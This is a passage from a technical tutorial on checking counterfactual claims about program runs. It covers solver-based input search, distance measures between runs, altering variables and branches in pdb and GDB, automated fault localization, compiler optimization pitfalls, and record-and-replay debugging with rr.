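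Some conditions are hard to produce even when a tool is given the exact location to target. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues looked for inputs that would expose small artificial changes, known as mutants, in 47 Unix utilities. Such an input has to reach the changed line, alter the program state there and carry the difference through to the output. They concentrated on changes that both the developers' tests and the symbolic execution tool KLEE had missed. Even the best method, their directed search, exposed only 37% of these in two hours. A simpler search that aimed only to alter the state exposed 17%. KLEE alone exposed none, but they had selected changes that it had already missed.

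### When several inputs fit

*Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) points out that a single path can correspond to many runs. In `quote`, 18 inputs make the cost 40. In 11 of them the weight is 10 or less and the parcel goes by bike, and in the other seven it goes by van, so the general claim "whenever the cost is 40, the parcel goes by bike" is false. But the original claim was about the call `quote(8, 10)`, and a similar input seems a fairer test than a random one. This applies Lewis's idea of the nearest world to runs, and it requires a measure of how near two runs are.

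Groce and colleagues count the values that differ. They give every assignment in the program its own name and compare the two runs name by name:

d(a, b) = Σ Δ(i),

where Δ(i) is 0 if assignment i has the same value in runs a and b, and 1 if it doesn't. Loops need a maximum number of passes so that both runs have the same list of assignments. For `quote`, the variable cost becomes three separate entries (the two constant assignments to vehicle never differ, so the table leaves them out):

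| Value | `quote(8, 10)` | `quote(8, 24)` | `quote(12, 11)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| distance | 10 | 24 | 11 |
| cost before the `if` | 26 | 40 | 35 |
| weight > 10 | false | false | true |
| cost as the indented line would set it | 31 | 45 | 40 |
| cost at `return` | 26 | 40 | 40 |
| vehicle at `return` | bike | bike | van |
| Differences from the original | 0 | 4 | 7 |

(The fifth row includes values for a line that two of the runs skip. Groce and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive but keep it because it makes the measure much easier to compute.)

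By this count, `quote(8, 24)` is the nearest of the 18 runs, and the claim is true. If we instead add up how far the inputs moved, the nearest run is `quote(12, 11)`, with a total of 5 (4 for weight and 1 for distance) compared with 14 for `quote(8, 24)`. The parcel goes by van in that run, so the claim is false.

Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, study three other measures. Under the first, runs are closer the longer they agree from the start. The second, Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two records of equal length differ. The third, Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one record into the other. They give a small system in which a certain step is a cause of the outcome by Hamming distance but not by the first measure, which shows that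 the choice matters. They leave open which measure gives sensible answers in which situations, and say that finding out would take experiments.

For claims about a single call, Groce's count seems the better default. It ignores how close two values are, so a weight of 9 differs from 8 just as much as a weight of 90 does, which fits Lewis's ranking. Measuring how far the inputs moved does take closeness into account, but the result also depends on units. If the weight is in kilograms, switching to grams would turn a change of 4 into one of 4,000, making `quote(8, 24)` the nearest run and the claim true. Domain knowledge can override both measures. *Causal Testing* mentions rental applications, where a different address may matter much less than a different salary.

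Even with a fixed distance measure, several runs can tie for nearest. For the claim "if n were 4, the average would be higher", the smallest edit to [4, 6, 8] is to insert one number. Inserting 10 raises the average from 6.0 to 7.0, but inserting 0 lowers it to 4.5. The explain tool picks arbitrarily among ties. That is reasonable when a programmer wants one helpful example, but here the verdict would depend on which run the tool happened to pick.

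Parreaux and colleagues require a claim to hold in all the nearest runs. By that rule the claim fails, but so does its opposite, "if n were 4, the average would not be higher", so the tester can say only that the average *might* be higher. The tester can usually do better by finding a condition that separates the inputs that raise the average from those that don't. Inserting a number v makes the average (18 + v) / 4, which is greater than 6 exactly when v is greater than 6. "Higher if the added number is above 6" is more useful to report than either verdict, and the speaker can then say whether they had such a number in mind. If the tester finds no simple condition, they should report at least one input for which the claim holds and one for which it doesn't, along with the measure by which both count as close.

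### Conditions that no input can produce

Sometimes the search fails because no suitable input exists. Suppose the person who made the claim about the delivery insists that the distance stay at 10. On the first path, 2w + 10 = 40 gives w = 15, which contradicts w ≤ 10. On the second, 2w + 10 + 5 = 40 gives w = 12.5, which isn't a whole number. A solver reports each set of conditions as "unsatisfiable". Because `quote` has only these two paths, no permitted weight can make the cost 40 over that distance.

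The result depends on which inputs the tester told the solver to allow. If weights can be fractions, 12.5 is a solution and the parcel goes by van. To show that no input reaches the stated line, the tester also has to rule out every path to it, since the program may get there another way if one path is impossible. The Fuzzing Book's *Symbolic Fuzzing* uses a function that classifies triangles by testing whether a = b, then a = c, then b = c. No input makes the first two true and the third false, but many inputs reach the third test.

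A solver can also return "unknown", which means that it failed to find an answer, not that the conditions are unsatisfiable. *Automatically Generating Test Cases for Safety-Critical Software via Symbolic Execution* (2022) lists two reasons why a solver may fail on a path that some input could follow: the conditions may take too long to solve, or they may involve a kind of mathematics that the solver doesn't support. Equations that multiply unknowns together often cause trouble, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still counts them among the hard cases. Ball and Daniel give the example of a branch that runs only if x³ + y³ = z³ for positive whole numbers. No such numbers exist, by Fermat's Last Theorem, but Ball and Daniel don't think it reasonable to have a solver search for them.

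Loops are the other obstacle. Each list length gives a different path through `average`, so the tool never runs out of paths to examine. CrossHair's developers say that checks on inputs of arbitrary size usually end in "unknown" for this reason. A tester can limit the list to, say, ten numbers, but the result then covers only lists up to that length.

If the antecedent is impossible, no input change can test the claim. The tester should say so and ask whether the speaker would let something else vary, such as the distance, or meant only that variable to change.

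### What else the new input changes

The main strength of changing the input is that every state in the altered run is reachable. If that run crashes on an input the function is supposed to accept, the tester has found a bug that a caller could trigger.

The drawback is that several things usually change at once. In the table above, editing the distance alone changed four values. Groce and colleagues give an example in which changing one input from 1 to 0 changes three later variables, x, y and z, although the check that failed depends only on x and y. Their method restores each changed value to its original setting wherever the check still passes without the change. This leaves a shorter list of differences, but the program may not be able to produce that combination of values, so the list helps to interpret the altered run and can't replace it.

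*Causal Testing* recommends comparing inputs that differ in only one factor, since otherwise it is hard to know which difference mattered. Even then, changing one character can make the program take a completely unrelated path, so the paper also proposes comparing the statements and method calls that the two runs executed.

In `average`, a longer list normally changes both n and total. The input [4, 6, 8, 10] raises n from 3 to 4, which lowers the average, and total from 18 to 28, which raises it, so the result of 7.0 combines the two effects. The input [4, 6, 8, 0] comes closer to isolating n because total stays at 18, and the result of 4.5 shows the effect of dividing by a larger n. However, the list is still longer and the loop runs one more time. This method also relies on zero not changing a sum, and many programs have no equivalent value. To change only n before the division, the tester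 has to interrupt the run and overwrite n.

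## Changing a variable or a branch during a run

A debugger can stop `average` just before the division and overwrite n there, leaving the list and the total as they were. Saved in a file called mean.py, the function has these line numbers:

```
 1  def average(xs):
 2      n = len(xs)
 3      total = 0
 4      for i in range(n):
 5          total += xs[i]
 6      if not xs:
 7          return 0
 8      return total / n
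 9
10  print(average([4, 6, 8]))
```

To find out what the call would have returned if it had divided by 4, the tester stops the run at line 8, sets n to 4, reads the value back and lets the program continue. The commands are nearly the same in pdb, the debugger that comes with Python, and in GDB, a debugger for C and other compiled languages. The GDB column assumes a C version with the same line numbers.

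| Step | pdb | GDB |
|---|---|---|
| Start the debugger | `python -m pdb mean.py` | `gdb ./mean` |
| Stop once at line 8 | `tbreak 8`, then `continue` | `tbreak 8`, then `run` |
| Read the old value | `p n` | `print n` |
| Write the new one | `! n = 4` | `set var n = 4` |
| Read it back | `p n` | `print n` |
| Let the program continue | `continue` | `continue` |

The Python run prints 4.5, which is 18 / 4. Adding a zero to the list also gave 4.5, but in this run the list still has three items and the loop runs three times, as in the original. *Altering Execution*, a chapter of the GDB manual, presents such changes as experiments. A programmer who thinks they have found an error can correct its effect by hand and see whether the rest of the run comes out right.

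Details of debugger syntax can spoil a test. In pdb, `n` is short for the command `next`, so when the tester assigns to a variable named n, a leading exclamation mark marks the line as a Python statement. GDB has a command called `set width`, so `set width=47` fails to change a program variable named width, whereas `set var width=47` works. A tester who only wants to know whether n is zero needs GDB's `print n==0`, because `print n=0` stores 0 in n before displaying it and so changes the run.

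A useful check is to stop at the same line in a separate run and assign n the value it already has. That run should return 6.0. If it doesn't, stopping the program or writing to it has disturbed something else, and the real test will be hard to interpret.

### Stopping at the right moment

A line in a loop runs many times, so the tester has to choose an occurrence as well as a line. In pdb, `break 5` sets a breakpoint on line 5, and `ignore 1 1` makes breakpoint 1 skip one visit, so the run stops at the second. The command `break 5, i == 1` stops at the same visit by testing the value of `i`.

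For the claim "if n were zero the loop would be skipped", here is what happens when the tester sets n to 0 at different stops in the call on [4, 6, 8]:

| Where the run stops | Passes through the loop | Final total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2 | 3 | 18 | 6.0 |
| Line 4, first visit | 0 | 0 | Division by zero |
| Line 5, first pass | 3 | 18 | Division by zero |
| Line 8 | 3 | 18 | Division by zero |

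Only the second row tests the claim. A change at line 2 comes too early, and a change at line 5 or later comes too late because Python has already evaluated `range(n)`.

The last three rows end with the same error message, so a tester who looks only at how the program ends can't tell whether the loop ran. A second breakpoint on line 5 shows whether it did. Pdb also stays open when the program crashes, and `p total` then shows 0 or 18.

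The same change can have a different effect in another language. A C loop written as `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` compares i with n before every pass. Unless the compiler has optimized that comparison, setting n to 0 during the first pass ends the loop after that pass, and the total is 4.

For a test that someone will repeat, a script is more reliable than typing commands. The following code, in place of line 10, makes the change at the first visit to line 4 and records every line that `average` runs:

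```python
import sys
lines = []

def watch(frame, event, arg):
    if frame.f_code is average.__code__ and event == "line":
        if frame.f_lineno == 4 and 4 not in lines:
            frame.f_locals["n"] = 0
        lines.append(frame.f_lineno)
    return watch

sys.settrace(watch)
try:
    average([4, 6, 8])
except ZeroDivisionError:
    pass
sys.settrace(None)
print(lines)
```

The script prints [2, 3, 4, 6, 8]. Line 5 is missing from the list, so the loop body never ran. Without the line that changes n, the script prints eleven numbers, one for each step of the original trace.

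### Python versions

The script is dependable only in Python 3.13 or later. It writes to `frame.f_locals`, which gives access to the local variables of a function call in progress. In Python 3.12 and earlier, this was a dictionary copy of those variables. *PEP 667* (Shannon and Gao, 2021), the proposal that changed this, gives the example of a function that sets x to 1, writes 2 to x through `f_locals` and prints x. Python 3.12 prints 1 because the write changes only the copy. Debuggers could copy the dictionary back, but an old copy could then overwrite variables that had changed in the meantime.

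Since Python 3.13, writing to a frame's `f_locals` changes the variable directly. According to the *pdb* manual page, assignments typed at the debugger's prompt now take effect immediately too. But inside a function, the built-in `locals()` now returns a fresh copy on each call, so `locals()["n"] = 0` never changes `n`.

The pdb command `interact` can similarly mislead the tester, because it opens a Python prompt with its own copy of the variable names. If the tester types `n = 0` there and reads n back, the prompt shows 0, but the program's n is still 3. Lists are shared, however, so `xs.append(10)` at that prompt does change the program's list. The tester should read values back at the ordinary pdb prompt.

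### Forcing a branch or skipping a statement

Some antecedents describe the path a run takes without mentioning a variable. For example, `quote(8, 10)` returned "bike" and 26, and someone might say, "if the parcel had gone by van, it would have cost 5 more". To check this, the tester can stop at `if weight > 10` and send the run into the indented lines while the weight stays at 8. The function then returns "van" and 31, so the claim is true. Raising the weight to 12 before the call would test a different claim, because it also raises the basic cost, and the result would be 39.

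A tester can also suppress a statement. If the tester skips only `cost += 5` in the call `quote(12, 11)`, the parcel still goes by van but costs 35 instead of 40.

Testers can force a branch in both pdb and GDB with `jump`, which sets the next line to run. In pdb, it works only in the innermost function call and can't enter the middle of a `for` loop. According to the GDB manual's page *Continuing at a Different Address*, `jump` changes where the program continues but leaves memory as it was, so variables that the skipped lines would have set keep their old values. GDB also resumes the program immediately after the jump, so testers often set a temporary breakpoint at the destination first.

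A tester should force a branch only if the antecedent is about that branch. In `average`, jumping from line 4 to line 6 skips the loop while n stays at 3, and the function returns 0 / 3, or 0.0. That is a fair test of "if the loop were skipped, the function would return 0", but not of any claim about n.

Jumping by hand becomes tedious when a branch runs thousands of times. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2013), in *A State Alteration and Inspection-based Interactive Debugger*, describe an extension of GDB, built at the University of California, Riverside, with commands for these changes:

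| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `switch file:line` | Reverses the outcome of a condition |
| `suppress file:line` | Skips a statement |
| `checkpoint` | Saves the current state |
| `rollback id` | Returns to a saved state |

The first two can apply to every occurrence (which amounts to editing the source code), only the next one, or the nth. The debugger changes the machine code as the program runs, so there is no need to recompile.

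After a rollback, the tester can try another change from the same point. Memory addresses also stay the same, which helps because Linux normally randomizes them from one run to the next. Files return to their earlier positions, but a user who typed something at the console has to type it again. Wang and colleagues measured the saving on a 118-second run of the calculator program bc. Returning to a late checkpoint saved a lot of time, and more with each repetition. For an early checkpoint, the cost of recording the checkpoints cancelled the benefit. (The later DrDebug, which Wang, Patil and colleagues (2014), in *DrDebug*, built for replaying recorded runs, supports GDB's regular commands except those that change the state.)

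Wang and colleagues tried the debugger on five known memory bugs: a stack buffer overflow, a heap buffer overflow, memory freed twice, a pointer to memory already freed, and a null pointer. The stack overflow was in the compression program ncompress, which copied long file names into an array that was too short and overwrote the return address of the function comprexx. The crash disappeared when they skipped the call to comprexx or reversed either of two earlier conditions. They say a programmer would then have high confidence that comprexx is faulty. That seems too quick, because skipping a function also skips any crash inside it, including one caused by bad data from elsewhere. Skipping only the copy into the array, which they also suggest, is a more informative test.

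The HTML checker Tidy crashed because it freed the same memory twice. Skipping the final call to any one of four functions prevented the crash, as did reversing the last outcome of any one of three conditions. The actual mistake was in another function, which lacked a statement to make a separate copy of some data. Each altered run correctly showed that its change would have prevented the crash, but none of the changes was where the code needed fixing.

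These are case studies of bugs that had already been diagnosed. They show that the commands work on real programs with up to 281,000 lines of code, but they don't measure whether the commands help programmers find unfamiliar bugs faster.

### Letting a program choose the change

A counterfactual claim usually specifies which branch or value to alter, so one altered run may be enough to test it. When the location of a bug is unknown, automated debugging tools try many such changes and keep those that turn a failing run into a correct one.

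Zhang, Gupta and Gupta (2006), in *Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching*, describe a tool that reruns a failing program on the same input, reverses the outcome of a branch condition one time the program evaluates it, and checks the output. The tool then tries the next outcome in a new run. They chose branches because a condition has only two possible outcomes, while an integer has billions of possible values. In runs of seven utility programs, the relevant branches made up less than 7% of the instructions executed.

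That still leaves many candidates, so the order in which they are tried matters. One strategy starts with the last branch before the failure and works backwards. Another starts with the branches most closely connected to the wrong output through the program's data and control flow. For one bug in the build tool make, the first strategy needed 155,492 reversals and the second needed 102.

For 15 of 20 faults, the tool found a branch reversal that removed the failure. All but one of these searches took less than 35 seconds, while one of the unsuccessful searches took more than six hours. Three of the other five faults were too complex for any single reversal to correct. In the remaining two, the mistake was in calculating the output value, so taking another path didn't help.

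Reversing a branch can correct a program's output even when the branch's condition is not faulty. One version of flex, a tool that generates text scanners, used `base[i+1]` instead of `base[i]`. This gave a later condition the wrong data, and the program printed a 1 instead of a 0. Reversing that condition's result once corrected the output, although the condition itself was correct. The condition was faulty in only four of the 15 cases.

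Zhang and colleagues count a change as removing a crash if the altered run reaches the instruction that crashed and gets past it, and as a failure if the run crashes there again. If the run never reaches that instruction, they treat the result as unclear and keep searching, because the problem may still be there. A tester checking the claim "if this branch had gone the other way, the crash would not have happened" can be less strict, since a run that avoids the instruction also avoids that crash. But such a run doesn't show that the instruction would have been safe.

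Reversing a branch can also create an endless loop. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loop that runs while i is not 1000 and adds 1 to i each time. If the tester forces another pass when i is 1000, i continues to 1001, 1002 and so on, so the condition never stops the loop. Their tool ends a run after a very large number of steps. A tester working by hand also needs a time limit, and should report when a run reaches it.

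Jeffrey, Gupta and Gupta (2008), in *Fault localization using value replacement*, introduced a broader method that changes values as well as branches. The tool replaces the values used in one execution of a statement, then lets the program continue and checks whether the output becomes correct. To keep the search finite, it tries only values seen at the same statement in another test or at another point in the same run.

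For example, suppose a program should require at least four arguments but contains the condition `argc < 3`, where `argc` is the number of arguments. It wrongly accepts three arguments. In another test, `argc` was 2, so the tool changes it from 3 to 2 at that line. The program then correctly prints "Too few", so the tool marks the line as suspect.

Changing a value can correct the output by coincidence. If a bug in `quote` added 6 for a van instead of 5, `quote(12, 11)` would return a cost of 41. Changing the distance from 11 to 10 would give the right cost, 40, although the distance was never wrong. The method therefore repeats the search on several failing tests and ranks each statement by the number of tests in which changing its values corrected the output. On 129 faulty versions of seven small programs, it ranked the faulty statement first, with no ties, 39 times. Tarantula, a method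 that compares how often failing and passing tests execute each statement, did so five times.

The main drawback is the number of runs needed. In *Effective and Efficient Localization of Multiple Faults Using Value Replacement*, Jeffrey, Gupta and Gupta cut the slowest search from more than 14 hours to 27 minutes. Their tool copies the running program at the point of the change and tries each new value in a separate copy, so it doesn't have to start again each time. It also runs copies in parallel. Copying suits vague antecedents such as "if n were smaller", since the tester can try 2, 1 and 0 from the same state. However, the copies initially share their positions in open files, so Jeffrey and colleagues had to separate the input and output of each copy.

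### States that no input can produce

The strongest objection to changing state is that the program might never reach the state being tested. If the tester pauses the program at the first visit to line 4 and sets n to 4, the loop adds 4, 6 and 8, then tries to read a fourth item and fails with an `IndexError`. As with the division by zero, no caller could trigger this error, because line 2 always sets n to the list's length.

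An unreachable state doesn't always cause a crash. Setting n to 2 gives 5.0, which looks ordinary, but no call on [4, 6, 8] returns it. Value replacement makes unreachable states less likely but can still produce them. A value that occurred in another run is realistic on its own, but it may not fit the rest of the current state. In the example above, argc becomes 2 while the program still has three arguments.

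The easiest way to detect an unreachable state is to check an invariant, a condition that always holds at a given point in the program. For `average`, n equals `len(xs)` at line 4. The tester can evaluate `n == len(xs)` in the debugger immediately after the change, and False means the state is unreachable. Invariants can come from the code, its documentation or its existing assertions. If there are none, the tester can log the variables over many ordinary runs and look for relations that always hold. These relations are only possible invariants, since one may hold in every logged run because the tests were too alike.

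Passing every known invariant doesn't prove that a state is reachable. For stronger evidence, the tester can use a solver, as when searching for an input. The question is now whether any permitted input leads to this whole state at this line. Suppose someone stops `quote` at its `return` line with vehicle set to "van" and changes cost to 20. A van requires a whole-number weight w of at least 11, so the solver needs

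w ≥ 11, d ≥ 0 and 2w + d + 5 = 20.

The smallest possible cost for a van is 27, so there is no solution.

When checking whether a real run could reach an altered state, the tester can often ignore variables that the rest of the run no longer reads. Suppose the tester pauses `quote(8, 10)` at `return` and changes `cost` from 26 to 40. No real run can reach that full state, because that weight and distance give a cost of 26. But the `return` line reads only `vehicle` and `cost`, and `quote(8, 24)` reaches it with the same values of both, so from there on the altered run is identical to a real one.

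When it matters that the state is unreachable, testers usually change the linked variables together. For n = 4, the tester could also type `xs = xs + [10]` at the first visit to line 4. The function then returns 7.0, as it does for [4, 6, 8, 10]. `xs.append(10)` would give the same result but would also change the caller's list, which the caller may use again.

A tester who updates many linked variables by hand can easily miss one, so it is safer to make the change earlier and let the program compute the rest. If the tester adds the 10 at line 2, before `n = len(xs)` runs, Python sets n to 4. Either way, the repaired test is close to an input change and no longer shows the effect of n alone.

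Some claims can be checked by changing a variable without updating the rest of the program state to match. "If n were zero at this line, the loop would be skipped" is about what the line does with n, and `range(0)` is empty even if the list still has items. Similarly, changing n to 4 just before the division shows what the division would return, even though no real call with three items divides by 4.

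An unreachable state can also be exactly what someone is asking about. Take the claim "if n ever got out of step with the list, the function would raise an error". People ask such questions when they worry about memory corruption or a future edit that breaks line 2. For [4, 6, 8], setting n at the first visit to line 4 gives:

| n | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | `IndexError` |
| 2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 0 | Division by zero |
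| −1 | −0.0 |

The claim is false for three of these values. (The last row also covers "if n were −1", which no input can test. The loop is skipped because `range(-1)` is empty, and Python treats −0.0 as equal to 0.)

Claims about what users or callers would see require a state the program can reach. If the solver can't decide whether the state is reachable, the tester should report the result as conditional on the program being able to reach it.

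### Compiler traps

In compiled languages, the variable a debugger shows may not be the one the program uses. Optimizing compilers rearrange code to make it run faster, on the assumption that nothing outside the program will change its variables.

A compiler may replace a variable with a constant. If a C function contains `int verbose = 0;` and later `if (verbose) log_result();`, the compiler can determine that the condition is never true and delete both the test and the call. The tester then can't produce a log message by changing `verbose`. GDB may show the variable as `<optimized out>` or refuse to change it, which at least makes the problem visible.

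A change that doesn't affect the run is harder to notice when the program has two copies of a value. Processors work fastest with values in registers, small storage locations inside the processor, so a compiled program may load n from memory once and keep using the copy in a register. If GDB changes the copy in memory, reading n back shows the new value while the loop continues with the old one. The compiled program may also calculate the array's end address before the loop starts and compare each position with that address instead of comparing i with n. Changing n during the first pass then has no effect on the loop, as in a Python loop over range(n).

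A compiler can also remove a branch by turning a short `if` into an instruction that selects one of two values without jumping, which leaves no jump for a tool to reverse. Zhang and colleagues' tool also skips `switch` statements, because they can have more than two outcomes.

For these reasons, after reading the value back, the tester should also check that the change has an effect at the next line that uses the variable. If it has none, the simplest remedy is to compile without optimization, using `-O0` in GCC and Clang. If that makes the program too slow, declaring the variable `volatile` in C forces the program to read it from memory each time.

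Both remedies produce a slightly different program. A correct program should behave the same, apart from its speed and small rounding differences. If the program has memory errors, however, a new memory layout can hide a crash or move it. The tester should repeat the original run with the new build before changing anything. If the failure no longer occurs, that build can't be used to test claims about the failure.

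## Using record-and-replay debuggers to hold everything else fixed

Rerunning `average` is easy because its result depends only on the list. Many programs also depend on the clock, random numbers or the order in which threads run, so a second run can differ from the first even if nobody changes anything. The function with a hidden number r that Vashishtha and colleagues wrote is a small example. Here it is as part of a C program (without the `#include` lines):

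```c
int f(int x) {
    int r = 2 + rand() % 7;
    if (x > 15) {
        if (r < 5)
            return x + r;
        return r * x;
    }
    return r - x;
}

int main(void) {
    srand(time(NULL));
    printf("%d\n", f(20));
}
```

The first line of `main` seeds the random number generator with the current time in seconds. The function then draws a whole number r from 2 to 8.

Suppose a run printed 120, and someone says, "if x had been 10, it would have printed −4". The value of r must have been 6, because only 6 × 20 gives 120. With x at 10, the program would have printed 6 − 10, which is −4, so the claim is true. Rerunning the program with x at 10 wouldn't test the claim, because the program would draw a new r.

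A recording makes Pearl's abduction step unnecessary, even when several values of r would fit the output. A record-and-replay debugger logs a run's nondeterministic events (in this program, the clock reading) and supplies the logged values when it reruns the program. Every replay uses the same seed, so r is always 6 and the tester can read it directly. But the original run must have been recorded. A tester who starts recording later gets a different run with its own r, and repeated trials may then be the only option.

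### How rr records a run

rr is a free debugger for Linux that Mozilla started in order to debug Firefox. The command `rr record ./draw` runs a program called draw and saves a recording, and `rr replay` opens the latest recording in GDB. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability Extended Technical Report*, explain how it works.

Processors are mostly deterministic. Given the same memory, registers and instructions, they produce the same results, so rr doesn't need to log every step. It logs what passes into the program from the kernel, the core of the operating system.

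Most of this comes from system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as reading a file or receiving data from a network. While recording, rr lets the kernel carry out each call and then saves the changes it made to the program's registers and memory. To do this, rr needs a description of which memory each type of call can change. (Linux normally answers some simple requests, including the time, without entering the kernel. rr patches that code so that it makes a real system call.)

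During replay, rr stops the program just before it makes a system call, skips the call, and writes the saved results into registers and memory. The program in the example therefore gets the recorded time, whatever the clock now shows. If a program deleted a file during recording, replaying it doesn't delete the file again.

Threads are another source of nondeterminism. If two threads on different processor cores write to the same variable, the final value can depend on timing. rr avoids this by running only one thread at a time and recording when it switches between them. Bugs that depend on the order of the threads can still occur if a switch happens at the right moment. But rr can't reproduce bugs that occur only when memory changes reach two cores in different orders.

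To repeat a switch, rr has to find the exact point in the code where it happened. The same is true of signals, which are notifications that can interrupt a program between any two instructions. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a signal that arrived after a million instructions. If it were delivered three instructions later during replay, the program would probably be in a different state.

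Most processor counters are affected by things outside the program, such as hardware interrupts, so they can't reliably mark a point in its execution. O'Callahan and colleagues found one reliable counter on modern Intel processors, which counts completed conditional branches. Several instructions can share a branch count, so rr also checks the contents of the registers. Because the processor tends to stop the program dozens of instructions late, rr schedules the stop slightly early, then sets a breakpoint at the right instruction and continues until the branch count and registers match the recorded values.

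rr can also save checkpoints during a replay. It uses `fork`, a Linux system call that creates a copy of a process. The two copies share memory until one of them changes it, so a checkpoint usually takes less than ten milliseconds. To run "backwards", rr returns to an earlier checkpoint and replays forwards to the point the user wants.

### Speed and hardware

O'Callahan and colleagues measured rr on five workloads in 2017. The figures compare the running time with that of an ordinary run, which is 1:

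| Workload | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Firefox form tests | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| Samba network test | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Parallel software build | 7.85 | 11.93 |

The build was slow partly because it normally uses several cores at once, which rr doesn't allow. It also started 2,430 processes, most of them too short-lived to benefit from rr's faster way of recording system calls. The file copy benefits much more from that method, without which recording took almost 25 times as long as an ordinary run. Replay can be faster than the original run because rr skips the work of the system calls. rr's home page now lists slowdowns as low as 1.2 on Firefox's test suites.

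In 2017, rr couldn't run on ARM processors because the way they handled some memory operations made the branch count unreliable. It now supports certain 64-bit ARM designs, including Apple's M series. According to its installation notes, rr also runs on Intel processors from 2010 onwards and on certain AMD Zen processors. On Zen, rr is unreliable unless the user turns off one of the processor's optimizations, which can be done with a script in rr's repository. According to the change log, rr's developers added support for Intel's Arrow Lake and AMD's Strix Halo in autumn 2025.

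To run in a virtual machine, rr needs access to the processor's counters, which many cloud services don't provide. In *A tool to reverse debug OCaml/other binary runs*, a developer called sidkshatriya announced a modified version of rr that works without those counters.

A recording can also be evidence that someone else can check. O'Callahan (2017) reported that users could move recordings between machines with a new command, `rr pack`, which puts all the necessary files into the recording. rr also makes the second machine's processor appear to have the same features as the first's. rr can't supply instructions that the second processor lacks, so it is safest to replay on a similar machine.

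Recording can change how a program runs. rr runs all threads on one core, which changes their timing, so a failure that is common in ordinary use may never occur under rr. O'Callahan and colleagues added a "chaos mode" that randomly varies thread scheduling to make such failures more likely. Once rr records a failure, every replay reproduces it.

### Why a replay can't answer "what if"

A recording reproduces one run exactly, but a counterfactual claim is about a different run. The log contains the results of the original run's system calls, in order. If the altered run makes a call that the original didn't make, the log has no result for it.

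Suppose the program looks up a discount in a file whenever x is 15 or less. The original run, with x at 20, never opened that file. If the tester changes x to 10 during a replay, the program tries to open the file, but the next result in the log belongs to the call that printed 120. From this point, called the divergence, the altered run no longer matches the recording.

rr checks for divergence because it normally indicates a bug in rr itself. As O'Callahan (2016), in *How To Track Down Divergence Bugs In rr*, explains, it saves the registers and the branch count at most events and compares them during replay. Almost any change in the path through the code alters the branch count. In `f`, the original run tests two conditions and a run with x at 10 tests only one, so the count would be wrong by the next event even without the discount file.

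A change that affects only memory is harder to detect. Suppose a program stores the file name `a.txt` in memory and the tester changes it to `b.txt`. The program still makes the same type of system call, and the register holds the same address for the name. A replay that checked only registers and the branch count would miss the change and supply the recorded contents of `a.txt`, so the altered run would appear to show what the program does with `b.txt`. rr can also compare memory checksums, but its developers use this option to find bugs in rr, and it doesn't supply the contents of `b.txt`.

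This is a good reason for a replay debugger to refuse changes. It is also why the tester should check what happens between the change and the observable. If the program makes no system calls in that interval and no other thread interferes, the result depends only on the program's state, and the log isn't needed. In the original version of `f`, the only step left after changing x to 10 just after the draw is `return r - x`, so −4 is exact.

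### What replay debuggers let the user change

Replay debuggers differ in what they allow:

| Debugger | Can the user change a variable in the past? | What happens to the change |
|---|---|---|
| rr | Only in connection with a function call made from the debugger | rr discards it when the replay continues |
| GDB's own recorder | Yes, after confirming | GDB deletes the rest of the old log and continues from the changed state |
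| Microsoft's Time Travel Debugging | No | Not applicable |

Delve is a Go debugger that can use rr. According to a comment in its *rr.go* file, writing to memory under rr fails except during function calls. For these calls, rr creates a "diversion session", which Barrett (2021), in *gdb: replay diversion support*, describes as a clone of the process and of rr's own state. The user works with the clone until the next `continue` command, when rr destroys it and returns to the original replay.

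A diversion is enough to test the claim about `f`. After opening the recording with `rr replay`, the tester types:

```
tbreak f
continue
print f(10)
continue
```

The replay stops on entering `f`, before the function has drawn r. The state of the random number generator is in the program's memory, so the clone has a copy of it. The third command calls `f` in the clone, which draws 6 and returns −4. The last command discards the clone, and the original program goes on to print 120. (The temporary breakpoint matters, because an ordinary one would also stop the call in the clone.)

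If the tester stops the program after it has drawn r and then types `print f(10)`, the function draws the generator's next number, which may not be 6. The tester can instead read r from the recording and run a copy of the function with `int r = 6;` in place of the draw. This also works if `f` gets its random number directly from the kernel, whose generator isn't copied into the clone.

Diversions can be confusing because GDB doesn't track them. In a companion proposal for rr, *GDB support for replay diversions* (2021), Barrett lists hidden state that leaves GDB with wrong information and misleads its users. A variable changed while the clone is still open may seem to have its new value, then revert to the old one at the next `continue`. He proposes giving GDB explicit control over when diversions begin and end. O'Callahan supported the idea, but the proposal was still a draft in early 2025.

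GDB's own recorder, which the user starts with the command `record`, instead logs how each instruction changes registers and memory, which makes recording very slow. When the user goes back, GDB restores the logged values without executing the instructions again. If the user then changes a variable, GDB warns that the rest of the log will become unusable and asks for confirmation. Once the user confirms, the program runs live from the changed state and GDB records the new execution.

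For `f`, the tester starts recording at the beginning of the function, steps to a `return` line, goes back to `if (x > 15)` and types `set var x = 10`. The command `finish` then runs the function live to its end and shows −4, because r is still 6. But GDB restores only the program's registers and memory when it steps back. If the program read part of a file after that point in the recording, the kernel's position in the file doesn't go back, so the live run reads the next part instead of the same part again.

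Microsoft's tool for Windows programs lets users examine a recorded run but not change it. A tester can still use it to find r, then run an altered copy of the program separately.

Undo sells another time travel debugger. The company's own comparison with rr lists best-case slowdowns of 1.4x for Undo and 1.2x for rr, and lists replay on different processor models as a feature that only Undo has. Like rr, Undo rebuilds past states by running the program forwards from snapshots, so a changed run would need results that its log doesn't have.

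### Continuing live from a checkpoint

To run the program past the end of the log, the tester can replay the recording up to the change, alter the variable and let the program continue as an ordinary process. Everything before the change is the same as in the original run, including any random numbers already drawn. After the change, system calls go to the real kernel instead of being answered from the log, so they get new results.

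This requires more than a copy of the program's memory. During replay, rr doesn't open files or perform other kernel operations. It only reproduces their effects on the program. If the process went live, it might try to read from a file that its memory records as open but the kernel never opened. Scribe, a system developed at Columbia University, avoids this by performing system calls again during replay, so that the kernel is in a suitable state when the program goes live.

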